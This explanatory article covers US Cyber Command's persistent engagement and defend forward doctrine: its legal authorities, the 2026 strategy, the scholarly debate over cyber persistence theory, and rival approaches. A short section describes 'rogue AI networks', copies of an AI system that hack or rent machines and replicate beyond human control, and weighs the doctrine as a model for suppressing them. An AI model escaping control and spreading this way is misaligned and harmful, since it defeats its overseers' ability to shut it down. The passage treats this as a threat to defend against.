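# Persistent Engagement and Defend Forward: US Cyber Command's Doctrine and Its Use as a Model Against Rogue AI Networks

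## How Cyber Command moved from deterrence to continuous operations

Persistent engagement is the operating concept of United States Cyber Command, the US military command for cyberspace operations. Since 2018 the command's teams have worked against foreign hackers every day instead of waiting to respond to a serious attack. The Department of Defense's companion policy, defend forward, is to disrupt malicious cyber activity at or near its source, outside American networks. The two replaced an approach that relied mainly on deterrence, preventing an action by threatening punishment or by making the action unlikely to succeed. The doctrine grew out of rivalry between states, above all with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. It is also relevant to a newer problem, AI systems that copy themselves across the internet outside human control, because it aims to suppress a threat without expecting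 to eliminate it.

### The command and the National Security Agency

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009. It combined two older bodies, one that defended military networks and one that prepared attacks on other people's networks. It began under Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces. Congress authorized its promotion to a full combatant command in 2016, and President Donald Trump ordered it the following year, giving its chief the same standing as the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Pacific. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress gave it about $2.7 billion for fiscal 2025. Its assigned missions are to defend critical infrastructure and elections against malicious actors, defend the Pentagon's own networks, supply cyber options for other commands' campaigns, and work with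 allies. A group of teams called the Cyber National Mission Force does most of the work on the first mission.

The command is based at Fort Meade, Maryland, alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. One officer heads both, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". The command carries out military operations, including ones that disable an opponent's systems, and from the start it relied on the agency for people and equipment. General Timothy Haugh, who led both until April 2025, told Congress that a 2022 study had found that separate leaders would make protecting the country costlier and less decisive. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence sponsored that study, and the Congressional Research Service has raised the option of a new one independent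 of both departments.

Most of what the command contends with happens "below the level of armed conflict", meaning that it is hostile but does not amount to an act of war. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, defines the equivalent term "sub-threshold" the same way. Copying personnel files or knocking a bank's website offline for a day falls below this threshold, but cutting a city's power and causing deaths might not. No treaty defines exactly where the threshold is, and states exploit this uncertainty by choosing operations that do harm without giving the victim grounds to respond with armed force.

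### Why officials gave up on restraint

In its early years Cyber Command was what General Nakasone, who took it over in 2018, called a "response force". *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* (Nakasone, 2019) describes how the command guarded military networks, supported troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and kept capacity in reserve for a major attack on critical infrastructure. Planners held foreign targets "at risk" by preparing ways to strike them and keeping those ready for a moment of their choosing. The approval process suited this posture because it treated each operation as an exception that had to be justified. Under Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012, several agencies reviewed proposed operations, and any that seemed likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval.

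Nakasone puts the turning point in 2013, when capable adversaries had begun to operate continuously against American networks. Iranian hackers flooded banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013 and attacked the Sands casino company in 2014. North Korea attacked Sony Pictures the same year. In 2015 China disrupted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and stole security-related data from the federal Office of Personnel Management. Russia then interfered in elections in the United States and allied countries and sponsored attacks on the Ukrainian power grid. Theft of intellectual property continued throughout.

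None of this drew an armed response, and Nakasone argues that the attackers had planned it that way. The threat of retaliation had worked against conventional and nuclear war, so rivals moved to operations that were each too small to justify a war but together enough to shift power. A force held in reserve for a major attack had little to do while these operations accumulated.

Nakasone has an interest in this argument. He opens with a question Samuel Huntington put to the Navy in 1954, about what function it performed that obliged society to maintain it, and offers persistence as Cyber Command's answer. His list of incidents shows that rivals kept attacking while the military held back, but not that military restraint was the reason or that nothing short of military action worked. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Columbia University scholars Healey and Snyder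 (2026) give a counterexample from the same years: China drastically reduced its espionage and theft of intellectual property after the Obama administration pressed the matter at every level of government. They count this among the steepest drops in hostile activity, and no military operation produced it.

### What changed in 2018

Cyber Command's vision statement, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, came first, in the spring of 2018 (Nakasone dates it to March; others usually cite it as an April document). It set out the command's intention to operate globally, continuously and at scale against hostile activity short of armed attack. The command needed others to authorize this, since it could not grant itself legal power.

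Congress supplied part of the permission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018. When the government means to hide its role in an operation abroad, American law normally treats the operation as covert action, which requires a written finding by the president and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. The law exempts "traditional military activities", and lawyers had disagreed about whether clandestine military hacks qualified. Section 1632 of the act declared that they did, which let Cyber Command run them through the ordinary military chain of command. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reports that Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, still traces the department's whole posture to this authority.

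Section 1642 of the same act allows Cyber Command to take proportional action in foreign networks to disrupt campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The president and the defense secretary must first determine that the country is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign against the American government or people. Congress expressly included attempts to influence elections. The section does not cover other states or criminal gangs.

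Also in 2018, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13. Its text is secret, so the public knows it only through officials' descriptions. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that it replaced an Obama directive. It also cites a Joint Staff official, who said the memorandum delegated to the defense secretary "certain cyberspace authorities to do cyber effects operations for a particular mission". Unlike espionage, which only reads data from a system, an effects operation disrupts, damages or manipulates the system. By this account, the White House could approve a mission, and the secretary could then authorize operations within it without a new review each time. The government has not disclosed how broad a mission may be or which operations must still go to the president.

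Delegation also lets the secretary halt operations. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly ordered a one-day pause in offensive operations against Russia. The Pentagon reportedly denied that any such order existed, and the Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress may want to find out whether it did.

In September 2018, the Defense Department's Cyber Strategy made defend forward department policy, meaning that the military would disrupt or halt malicious activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. The Department of War article *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says* identifies the strategy as the source of Cyber Command's charge to defend forward and engage persistently. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The strategy set direction for the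 department and its budget, but the legal authority came from the act and the memorandum.

The Pentagon kept deterrence as one of its tasks when it changed its cyber strategy in 2018. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s Updated Cyber Strategy Focuses on ‘Assertively Defending’ U.S. Interests* (2018) reported that the strategy directed the department to deter cyber threats and also called for more offensive effort in peacetime as well as war. But officials gave up hope that deterrence would stop the daily intrusions and theft.

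### An operating concept and a policy

"Persistent engagement" and "defend forward" are worth distinguishing because the first is about the tempo of operations and the second is about where they take place. People often use the terms interchangeably, and the official texts encourage this. Nakasone, for example, calls defend forward a "concept" of Cyber Command.

Under persistent engagement, teams operate continuously instead of waiting for an incident, and they try to stay ahead of the adversary in knowledge and action. Nakasone includes domestic work in this, such as ongoing collaboration with American companies that hackers are likely to target. Building these relationships before a crisis helps defenders spot a pattern of malicious behavior before it becomes an attack.

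Defend forward, by contrast, is about where the military may and should act, which is beyond its own networks and as close as possible to the adversary. Nakasone compares this to the Navy, which does not defend the country by staying in port. In a hunt forward operation, for example, a Cyber Command team searches a partner country's networks for intruders at that country's invitation. This is much milder than breaking into a server in Russia, which the same policy also covers.

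Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, the scholars behind the doctrine, make a similar distinction. Their cyber persistence theory holds that security in cyberspace depends on keeping the initiative. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, their article in The National Interest, treats persistent engagement as the military's new operational approach and lists separately the authorities and policies that make it possible. A future government could therefore change one without the other, for example by forbidding operations in foreign networks while keeping its teams working at the same pace on domestic ones.

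### From the 2023 strategy to the language of dominance

The doctrine outlasted the administration that introduced it. In September 2023, the Pentagon under President Joe Biden released an unclassified summary of a new, classified cyber strategy. *Department of Defense overhauls cyber strategy* (Blair-Frasier, 2023) reported that the strategy built on the 2018 document, and officials said it drew on lessons from years of operations. The strategy also kept defend forward, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*.

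Trump's second administration published its *Cyber Strategy for America* on 6 March 2026. Under the first of six pillars, "Shape Adversary Behavior", the White House (2026) promises to use the full range of the government's defensive and offensive cyber operations, and to create incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversary networks. The role for private companies has gone further than it did in the 2018 documents. Defense One reports that in August 2026 the administration moved to let vetted American companies carry out government-approved operations against foreign criminal groups.

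In other respects, most analysts see continuity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) judges that each of the strategy's pillars mirrors earlier government policy. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan finds the strategy's emphasis on offense consistent with the shift of 2018. An Australian commentary, The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*, also describes the strategy as an evolution, in which offensive operations have become a routine instrument of statecraft.

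The publicity is new, though. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* observes that previous administrations kept largely quiet about offensive capabilities. The 2026 strategy opens with a list of successes, including the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and a warning that adversaries are "on notice". That warning is a deterrent threat, so deterrence is prominent again, alongside the doctrine that officials adopted because they found deterrence inadequate.

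Officials have also begun to talk about dominance. *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy* (Sutton, 2026), presented to the House Armed Services Committee in April, lists three priorities, "Integrate Across All Domains", "Gain Strategic Advantage in Cyberspace" and "Organize to Dominate". None is named after the 2018 doctrine, but much of the doctrine's substance remains. Sutton told the committee that the military must operate every day and continuously shape the battlespace, and that a purely defensive posture is no longer enough.

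The ambition is not wholly new, since the 2018 vision already had "superiority" in its title. Healey and Snyder nevertheless see officials as departing from the theory, which they read as leaning toward a rivalry "to be managed and not won outright". They think pursuing dominance makes such a rivalry harder to keep stable.

The purpose of the operations has also shifted. Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement to counter other people's hacking. Sutton now says cyber operations are more than a "cyber-on-cyber tool" and should be built into conventional campaigns, and Defense One reports that officials cite recent operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples. The same teams can only do so much at once, and CFR's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran and the Threats* questions whether the command can support a war while stepping up the separate disruption campaigns that the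 White House wants.

### General Rudd and Cyber Command 2.0

General Joshua Rudd has to manage this. Lieutenant General William Hartman ran the command as acting commander from Haugh's departure in April 2025 until Rudd's confirmation in early 2026. CFR describes Rudd as a career special operations officer with no direct cyber experience. Healey and Snyder think his selection makes a drive for dominance more likely, because earlier commanders came from signals intelligence, a profession they regard as more watchful and wary.

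Rudd's first report to the Senate only partly supports that reading. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) takes pride in the Venezuelan operation, but he also tells senators that the command is in "daily contact" with malicious actors, and he describes hunt forward missions and information-sharing with industry much as Nakasone might have. The stated purpose of that sharing is to make adversaries' campaigns more expensive for them and less consequential for the United States, a modest aim that falls short of dominance.

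Continuous operations need many skilled people, and the command has too few. Rudd concedes that when the Pentagon set up the command in 2010 and its operational teams in 2012, it did not fully foresee what sustaining operations at scale would take. He says the present force meets its readiness standards but is too small for the threat. Sutton also described a shortage in September 2026, saying that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have".

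Cyber Command 2.0, the attempted remedy, is largely a personnel reform. The Army, Navy and other services supply the command's people, and Pentagon officials had recognized for several years that recruitment, training and retention were not keeping pace. Hegseth approved the plan in the fall of 2025 and announced it publicly on 7 August 2026 as the largest transformation of the command in more than 16 years. *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (ANI, 2026) reported the announcement, in which he tied victory in every military domain to "cyber superiority". The plan calls for longer specialization and teams assembled for particular missions. It adds an organization to manage talent, a center for advanced training, and another where operators can test commercial technology. If it works, it will give the command more capacity for persistent engagement, or equally for any other doctrine.

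It is unclear whether the two 2018 terms, persistent engagement and defend forward, will survive in Pentagon policy. On 2 September 2026 Defense One, citing three unnamed people, reported that the department expected to release a new cyber strategy and an action plan early the following week. The strategy would be its first since 2023. Its publication remains unconfirmed. Sutton, whose office drafted the strategy, spoke publicly about the department's cyber posture on 22 September, and Otto's report of the event does not mention a release. Previews of the strategy focus on Sutton's three priorities and on giving commanders cyber options to plan alongside airstrikes. A strategy with that focus could keep defend forward as a heading or drop it.

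### Rogue AI networks

A rogue AI network is a set of copies of an AI system that run on many machines outside human control and can make further copies. The system might hack these machines or rent them, and no person or company can switch the whole network off. Eradicating it would require finding every copy, because a single missed one could start the spread again. If that isn't possible, the alternative is suppression, which means holding the number of copies and the harm they do at a tolerated level for as long as the network exists. Persistent engagement is a candidate model for suppression because Cyber Command has spent eight years doing similar work. Its teams look for intruders in networks they do not own, disrupt what they find, and expect to have to return. However, the doctrine was developed with governments in mind as opponents, and much of its reasoning concerns how governments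 behave when they can always reach one another's networks.

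## The case for constant contact

Most of that reasoning comes from Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, who all have close ties to the institutions they advise. Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Goldman is a strategist at the NSA. Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, was Cyber Command's first scholar-in-residence, and officials consulted him as they drafted the doctrine's core concepts. Their book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), describes how states behave in cyberspace and advises them on how they should behave. The description could be right even if the advice is wrong.

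### Five premises

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, derive their advice from a short list of features of cyberspace. Their argument runs in five steps:

1. Networks are interconnected. Governments, companies and households across the world use the same internet and often the same software.
2. Rivals are therefore in constant contact. Each can reach the other's networks at any hour, without moving forces that the other might notice.
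3. Vulnerabilities are abundant and always changing. A vulnerability is any weakness that an attacker could use, including careless users and bad procedures as well as faulty code.
4. States can exploit these vulnerabilities on a large scale without starting a war, and they have learned that doing so can bring strategic gains.
5. Gains therefore go to whoever keeps the initiative, and a state that holds back loses ground.

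A side has the initiative when it is the first to find vulnerabilities and exploit or close them, so that the other side must react. "Initiative persistence" means always seeking the initiative. A state that practices it tries to anticipate where rivals will break in and close those gaps, while studying the gaps in its rivals' systems. Persistent engagement is Cyber Command's version, but diplomats, prosecutors and companies can follow the same principle.

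Fischerkeller and Harknett call continuous action an imperative, not just an incentive. If states only had an incentive to exploit one another, a large enough threat could outweigh it, and deterrence might work. But if the structure of cyberspace makes any state that holds back less safe, threats lose most of their force, because stopping would itself be dangerous.

### What security rests on

Advocates of persistent engagement think strategists went wrong by applying ideas from two older environments to cyberspace. In the conventional environment of armies and borders, a state is secure if it can win a war. Its forces meet an enemy's only from time to time, and strong defenses can keep it safe in between. In the nuclear environment, no defense is good enough, since a few warheads that got through would destroy cities. Security there depends on avoiding war by convincing the other side not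 to fire. Deterrence theory grew out of this problem.

According to the book, security in cyberspace depends on holding the initiative, and states can change the balance of power there without fighting, which it calls a true alternative to war. Fischerkeller and Harknett describe the cyber and nuclear environments as opposites. Nuclear powers keep the peace by holding their fire and risk ruin by striking first, whereas states that hold back in cyberspace lose secrets and money to states that don't, and those states usually face little penalty. Harknett (2023), in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, adds that many countries had based their cyber strategies on a model of war and coercion that did not match what states were doing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the book strikingly ambitious for claiming that concepts like coercion and deterrence don't help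 to explain cyber security.

Fischerkeller and Harknett still see a role for deterrence. No state has yet hit the United States with a cyber operation severe enough to count as armed conflict, and they attribute this to deterrence, including deterrence by conventional forces. They want to reserve deterrence for crises and wars and use initiative persistence for everything below that level. The three scholars' second book, *Cyber Persistence and Campaigning* (2026), which Oxford University Press announced for November, extends the argument to crises and wars. According to the publisher's description, cyber campaigns are poor substitutes for conventional or nuclear weapons but can prepare favorable conditions before a crisis begins.

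### Exploitation and the fait accompli

Coercion depends on the victim's choices. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom needs the hospital to decide to pay. Exploitation, which Fischerkeller and Harknett define as gaining advantage by using other people's vulnerabilities, needs no decision from the victim, since a spy who copies an aircraft design already has what he came for. In Lawfare, Fischerkeller makes the same point about initiative persistence, which he says does not mainly aim to deprive a state of free choice.

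Exploitation can produce a fait accompli, a gain taken before the other side can respond. In diplomacy, the usual case is a government that occupies disputed land overnight and leaves its neighbor to decide whether to fight for it. The cyber version is harder to reverse because the victim may not discover the loss for months and cannot take back a copied file. The central prediction of Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett's *Cyber Persistence Theory* is that states will run campaigns of such faits accomplis and accumulate strategic gains below the level of armed conflict.

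A single theft seldom matters to a country's power, so the argument depends on the combined effect of many operations. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets (2020) argue that these operations are linked and that together they can weaken the sources of a rival's power without any armed attack. In their view, this explains why so many states put so much effort into them. They argue that scholars spent two decades debating whether cyberwar would ever happen and treated everything smaller as a nuisance.

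The most concrete figures concern North Korea. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite reports that it stole about $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges between 2016 and 2019, more than three times what it had made from counterfeiting money in the previous four decades. The stolen money supported its nuclear and missile programs. In The National Interest, the three scholars argue that Russia continuously tests democratic institutions and alliances, and that trust in democracy will erode if nobody contests this. Lost trust is much harder to measure than stolen money, and many other things also affect it.

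### A campaign of theft under two strategies

Suppose that a hacking group working for China spends five years stealing turbine designs from American manufacturers. It succeeds 40 times, and each theft saves Chinese firms $25 million in research, for a total of $1 billion. (The numbers are invented, to show how the reasoning works.)

Under a deterrent strategy, Washington tries to convince the group's masters that they will lose more by stealing than they gain. It must first decide what it will punish. Announcing a clear threshold lets the group steal just below it, but staying vague lets the group keep probing to find out what it can get away with. Kenneth Rapuano, then an assistant secretary of defense, described this dilemma to the Senate in 2017. American governments have mostly stayed vague, promising to respond at a time and in a manner of their choosing. Fischerkeller and Harknett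 point out that this vagueness goes against the classic texts on deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling warned that an adversary who sees loopholes in a commitment will expect the country that made it to use them.

To deter a rational thief, the penalty must also be large enough that its cost multiplied by the probability of punishment exceeds the gain. If Washington punishes one theft in ten with sanctions that cost China $50 million, the expected penalty is $5 million per theft, against a gain of $25 million. At that rate, each punishment would have to cost more than $250 million to deter the group.

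Fischerkeller and Harknett think real penalties fall well short of this. They cite a study of nearly 200 American sanctions cases that found a success rate of about 30%, and a United Nations study in which targeted sanctions changed the target's behavior only 10% of the time. Research on criminal charges against foreign hackers found little sign that the charges stopped further attacks. Sanctions also weaken as the target finds ways around them, while the stolen designs keep accumulating. However, these success rates come from all kinds of disputes, many of them over things a government would hardly give up, such as its weapons or its hold on power, so they are a weak guide to what China would do about turbine designs.

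Under persistent engagement, American officials try to make each theft harder or less useful instead of waiting for the group to be persuaded. Cyber Command studies the group's tools, perhaps by finding them on a partner country's network, and passes the details to the manufacturers so they can close the gaps. It also disrupts the servers the group operates from. Fischerkeller and Harknett give a real example of a coordinated response to Russian malware called VPNFilter. On 23 May 2018, the FBI seized infected web domains, the technology company Cisco published its findings, and an industry group sent its members instructions for protecting themselves.

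After a theft, other agencies can limit what the thief gains. In 2020 the State Department campaigned successfully against China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright. Fischerkeller and Harknett count this as initiative persistence, because it denied China a chance to make its practices look legitimate.

If all this stopped three of every eight thefts, the group would succeed 25 times instead of 40, and its gain would fall from $1 billion to $625 million. Under the theory, the strategy would still count as working, because the loss is smaller. But this result assumes that the group doesn't adapt. If it made 60% more attempts and the same share were stopped, it would again succeed 40 times. The theory gives a reason to disrupt the group, but no estimate of how quickly the group would recover.

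The history of Chinese theft also doesn't clearly favor one strategy over the other. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) call this agreement a failure because later evidence pointed to sustained campaigns by operatives based in China. But the security company FireEye confirmed a steep drop in Chinese theft, which Healey and Snyder credit to American political pressure.

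The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) objects that the agreement did not curb theft "in a sustained way", which is consistent with a temporary fall. But persistent engagement doesn't promise a permanent fall either. Its supporters can't dismiss diplomacy for bringing only temporary relief unless they can show that disruption brings more relief, or brings it with fewer resources.

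### Agreed competition

If every state follows this advice, many states will be working against one another continuously in cyberspace. Proponents of constant contact expect limits to develop anyway. They call the result agreed competition, a rivalry kept short of war by limits that states come to understand through repeated action, without a formal agreement.

The idea of tacit bargaining comes from Schelling, who in 1960 described how enemies who don't trust each other can still bargain. Each side acts in a recognizable pattern, so the other can work out which limits it is observing and adjust its own behavior. They don't need goodwill, only a shared interest in avoiding something worse. Fischerkeller and Harknett think tacit bargaining suits cyberspace because rivals there interact all the time. They argue that explicit bargaining, in which states negotiate and sign agreements, had gone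 badly: in 2017 a UN group of government experts deadlocked over rules for state behavior, and existing agreements were mostly among countries that already agreed with each other.

The word "agreed" in "agreed competition" has caused confusion. *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) uses it to describe what states do, without implying approval. States compete intensely through cyber operations but avoid anything equivalent to an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett concede that states have so far tacitly ruled out very little else. Washington may dislike an operation and work to defeat it even if the operation has broken no rule.

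Their best example of a more specific limit is again North Korea. It steals currency and the United States tries to stop it, but on the public evidence neither side tampers with the integrity of the currency itself, which would endanger the whole financial system. But North Korea has other reasons to hold back. It needs the money it steals to keep its value, and it may also lack the ability to tamper with the currency. Observers who see only that no tampering has occurred cannot easily tell a tacit agreement from self-interest. Schelling might not have seen this as a problem, since his bargains also rest on self-interest. But if self-interest alone explains the restraint, the continuous operations may have contributed nothing to it.

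The same doubt applies to the upper limit. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves credit American military strength with discouraging rivals from escalating to armed attack. If fear of the American military keeps states below that level, deterrence explains the limit without any appeal to interaction in cyberspace.

Tacit bargaining is also in tension with secrecy. Schelling's method requires each side to see what the other is doing and what it is choosing not to do. Yet on this account most cyber operations are anonymous by design, and a state that hides its role can't easily signal where it will stop. A supporter could reply that intelligence services usually work out who was responsible, and that some restraint is visible anyway, such as leaving the power on. That reply works better for large limits than for fine ones, because it is hard to see how a victim would learn that a hidden intruder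 had chosen to copy some files and not others.

Miller and Pollard (2019) broadly supported persistent engagement but disagreed with Fischerkeller and Harknett about what counts as escalation. They regarded China's thefts, North Korea's attack on Sony and Russia's social media campaigns as escalation already, since each country had become bolder over time. Fischerkeller and Harknett prefer to call this "interaction", meaning changes in the scale or intensity of campaigns that stay short of armed conflict, and keep "escalation" for moves meant to produce effects equivalent to an armed attack. The two are different, but under this definition a rivalry could get much worse every year without counting as escalation.

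Some proponents of constant contact also concede that a state that loses badly enough may stop competing in cyberspace and turn to war or the threat of war, so the more successful side should restrain itself. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the premise that restraint puts a state at a disadvantage in cyberspace. Both can hold only if restraint harms a state that is behind and is prudent for one that is far ahead, and these proponents offer no measure of where the change occurs. How much stability interaction has produced in practice is disputed, most recently in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (Harknett 2026).

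### How well the premises hold

Networks are interconnected, but how connected they are is partly a choice. A utility can keep its control systems off the internet, and a ministry can store its secrets on machines that outsiders cannot reach. Healey and Snyder use this against the theory, arguing that if constant contact exists because cyberspace has no defensible borders, building defenses is a more natural response than striking back. Fischerkeller and Harknett call better defense necessary but insufficient. The two pairs therefore disagree mainly about where to spend additional money, and the premises alone cannot settle that.

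The argument that constant contact leads to continuous conflict is weaker. Japan and Canada are at least as connected to American networks as North Korea is, but they don't rob American banks. The network's structure can't explain this difference, and politics is the obvious candidate. Healey and Snyder observe that cyber operations have always risen and fallen with relations between governments. The structure makes exploitation possible and easy, but a state's aims largely determine whether it takes part, so a change in those aims could reduce attacks even if the network stayed the same.

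The evidence on vulnerabilities is stronger. Fischerkeller and Harknett trace what happened after April 2017, when EternalBlue, an exploit (code that makes use of a vulnerability), became public. Within two months attackers had built it into WannaCry, which locked victims' files for ransom. A month later it was in NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data. Later that year criminals used EternalBlue to steal bank logins and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Attackers had used one vulnerability for four different purposes in about half a year, and a government could hardly have prepared a separate deterrent threat for each.

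The episode also exposes a problem that gets little attention in the case for constant contact. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, before the exploit became public, and later said the exploit had been stolen from the NSA. Rivals often run the same software, so a state that finds a flaw can keep it secret and use it, or report it and have it fixed for everyone, including its adversaries. Initiative persistence requires a state to exploit other people's vulnerabilities and reduce its own, but with shared software it often cannot do both at once.

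The premise that restraint loses ground has the least support for how much the argument depends on it. Fischerkeller and Harknett rely on 15 years in which American strategy gave priority to deterrence while hostile operations grew in frequency, scale and sophistication. Businesses and governments also moved much of their work online during those years, so attacks might well have grown under any strategy. The United States was not consistently passive, either. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is widely regarded as an American and Israeli operation. A fair test would compare states that held back with similar states that did not, but Fischerkeller and Harknett make no such comparison.

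### If China reasoned the same way

Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, objected that if the structure of cyberspace compels every connected state to seek the initiative, it compels China too. In Lawfare's *A Hypothetical Command Vision Statement for a Fictional PLA Cyber Command*, he rewrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision as if it came from China's military, the People's Liberation Army. He replaced American references with Chinese ones, adjusted some wording to fit, and left nearly everything else unchanged. The fictional Chinese command promises to achieve superiority in cyberspace, to operate continuously and globally, and to defend forward as close as possible to the source of hostile activity.

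Lin suspected that such a document would cause great consternation in the United States. The vision predicts that continuous pressure will force adversaries to move resources into defense and so reduce their attacks. Lin also asked whether the United States would respond that way if China applied the pressure. If Americans expect their government to hit back instead, they need a reason to think Beijing would behave differently.

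Lin's broader concern was norms, the informal rules about what states may do to one another's networks. Goldman had written that persistent engagement lets the United States draw lines between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Lin asked why other countries couldn't use the same method to promote the norms they prefer.

Fischerkeller answered in Lawfare's *Initiative Persistence and the Consequence for Cyber Norms*. He accepted that other states would act on the principle, and said some already were. He did not expect them to copy defend forward, because it reflects America's resources, laws and experience of fighting the Islamic State. He wrote that a Chinese equivalent of the 2018 vision would be neither shocking nor necessarily alarming. He also thought Lin had asked too much of the vision, which describes how one commander means to use his forces. He argued that promises to respect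 international norms belong in national strategies, and he listed several that include them.

He offered the early Cold War as a precedent. Over about two decades, the United States and the Soviet Union developed limits by watching each other's military behavior. For example, they avoided using force directly against each other's troops and did not harass each other's nuclear forces. When tacit limits were not enough, diplomats stepped in. Dangerous encounters between warships led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Ten years later, a private warning from Secretary of State George Shultz seems to have kept advanced Soviet fighter jets out of Nicaragua.

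Lin (2021), in *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*, agreed with much of this but was alarmed by China's intentions. He did not want China to use such a strategy to spread censorship or suppress dissent abroad. American government documents also treat Chinese cyber operations as a major threat. Lin concluded that, by Fischerkeller's logic, Washington would have no grounds to object to them. He also rejected the distinction between a commander's vision and national policy, because foreign governments read both and may assume the worst.

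Fischerkeller's answer is consistent as a prediction. Someone who thinks all states will seek the initiative shouldn't be surprised when China does, and can still want China to fail without accusing it of breaking a rule. But Washington has long told other governments that certain conduct, such as stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, is wrong for everyone. Under a strict reading of the theory, complaints like these are just another way to compete. A government can still make them, but it will find it harder to persuade neutral countries that it is defending a rule.

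The Cold War comparison is only partly encouraging. The limits Fischerkeller describes applied to troops, ships and arms shipments, which both sides could usually see, and both sides kept to them because they feared nuclear war. Cyber operations are mostly hidden, and the fear restraining them is weaker.

Symmetry also limits the security a state can gain by following the theory. According to the theory, security comes from anticipating vulnerabilities before others do, but two rivals can't both be ahead of each other. If both follow the advice equally well, each will spend more on the contest, possibly without either becoming safer. A state may still have to compete, since it would do worse by stopping alone. In that case, though, both would benefit from an agreement to do less if they could verify it, and the theory would give them a reason to seek one.

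### What would count against the theory

An ordinary increase in attacks would not refute the theory, which predicts that rivals will keep operating whatever the United States does. If attacks continue, a supporter can always say that the United States hasn't been persistent enough. Healey and Snyder object that if adversaries don't reduce their attacks, the theory offers little advice except to defend forward harder. In 2018 Healey had asked for criteria and a timetable by which the government would recognize failure, and he and Snyder still see none.

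Some observations would still be hard to reconcile with the argument. The most direct would be a well-connected state that attracts determined adversaries, protects only its own networks, and over many years loses no more than comparable states that also operate abroad. That would contradict the premise that restraint loses ground. If diplomacy or sanctions brought about a large and lasting fall in attacks, that would also count against the claim that such tools can't penalize attackers enough to change their behavior. The fall in Chinese theft is partial evidence of this, and its weight depends on how long the fall lasted.

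Agreed competition needs a separate test, because its proponents infer the agreement from what states do. If any behavior short of war counts as part of the competition, almost nothing but war could disprove the idea. It would become testable if its proponents named in advance a limit that they expect states to settle on through interaction, one below the level at which a state might fear armed retaliation. If rivals kept crossing that limit after years of contact, that would be evidence against the idea.

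Cyber Command could in principle test this advice more directly. It could suspend operations against one adversary for a year, continue them against another, and compare how much each stole or disrupted relative to its earlier record. Commanders are unlikely to volunteer for this. The one-day pause in operations against Russia that Hegseth reportedly ordered was far too short to show anything.

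## Rival views of how states should act in cyberspace

No government has tested persistent engagement in an experiment, so the case for it depends partly on how it compares with the alternatives. A government could instead rely on threats of retaliation, treat most intrusions as ordinary spying, or spend on defenses at home. Britain and Japan have adopted parts of the American approach and changed others.

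### Deterrence and norms

Scholars divide deterrence into punishment, which relies on threats, and denial, which makes attacks unlikely to succeed. Punishment can include sanctions, criminal charges and missile strikes as well as cyberattacks. Many governments also promote norms, hoping that several countries will together penalize a state that breaks them.

The best evidence for deterrence is the rarity of destructive attacks on great powers. Russia sponsored attacks on Ukraine's power grid but has caused no comparable blackout in the United States. Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, found a similar pattern in sabotage. The known or alleged cases involved regional powers. They included the operation against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and one that disabled thousands of workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The great powers seemed only to have prepared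 such attacks on one another.

Rovner, a political scientist at American University, doubts that threats can stop most cyber activity, which lends some credibility to his view that they can deter attacks on critical infrastructure. Such an attack takes a lot of time, money and organization, and the attacker has good reason to expect a ferocious response. Few states could carry one out, so the victim would also have a short list of suspects.

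Still, states may have other reasons to hold back. A blackout in peacetime gains an attacker little and uses up access that would be more valuable in a war. The comparison with Ukraine shows that Russia had the skill to cause a blackout, but Russia was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine and not with the United States.

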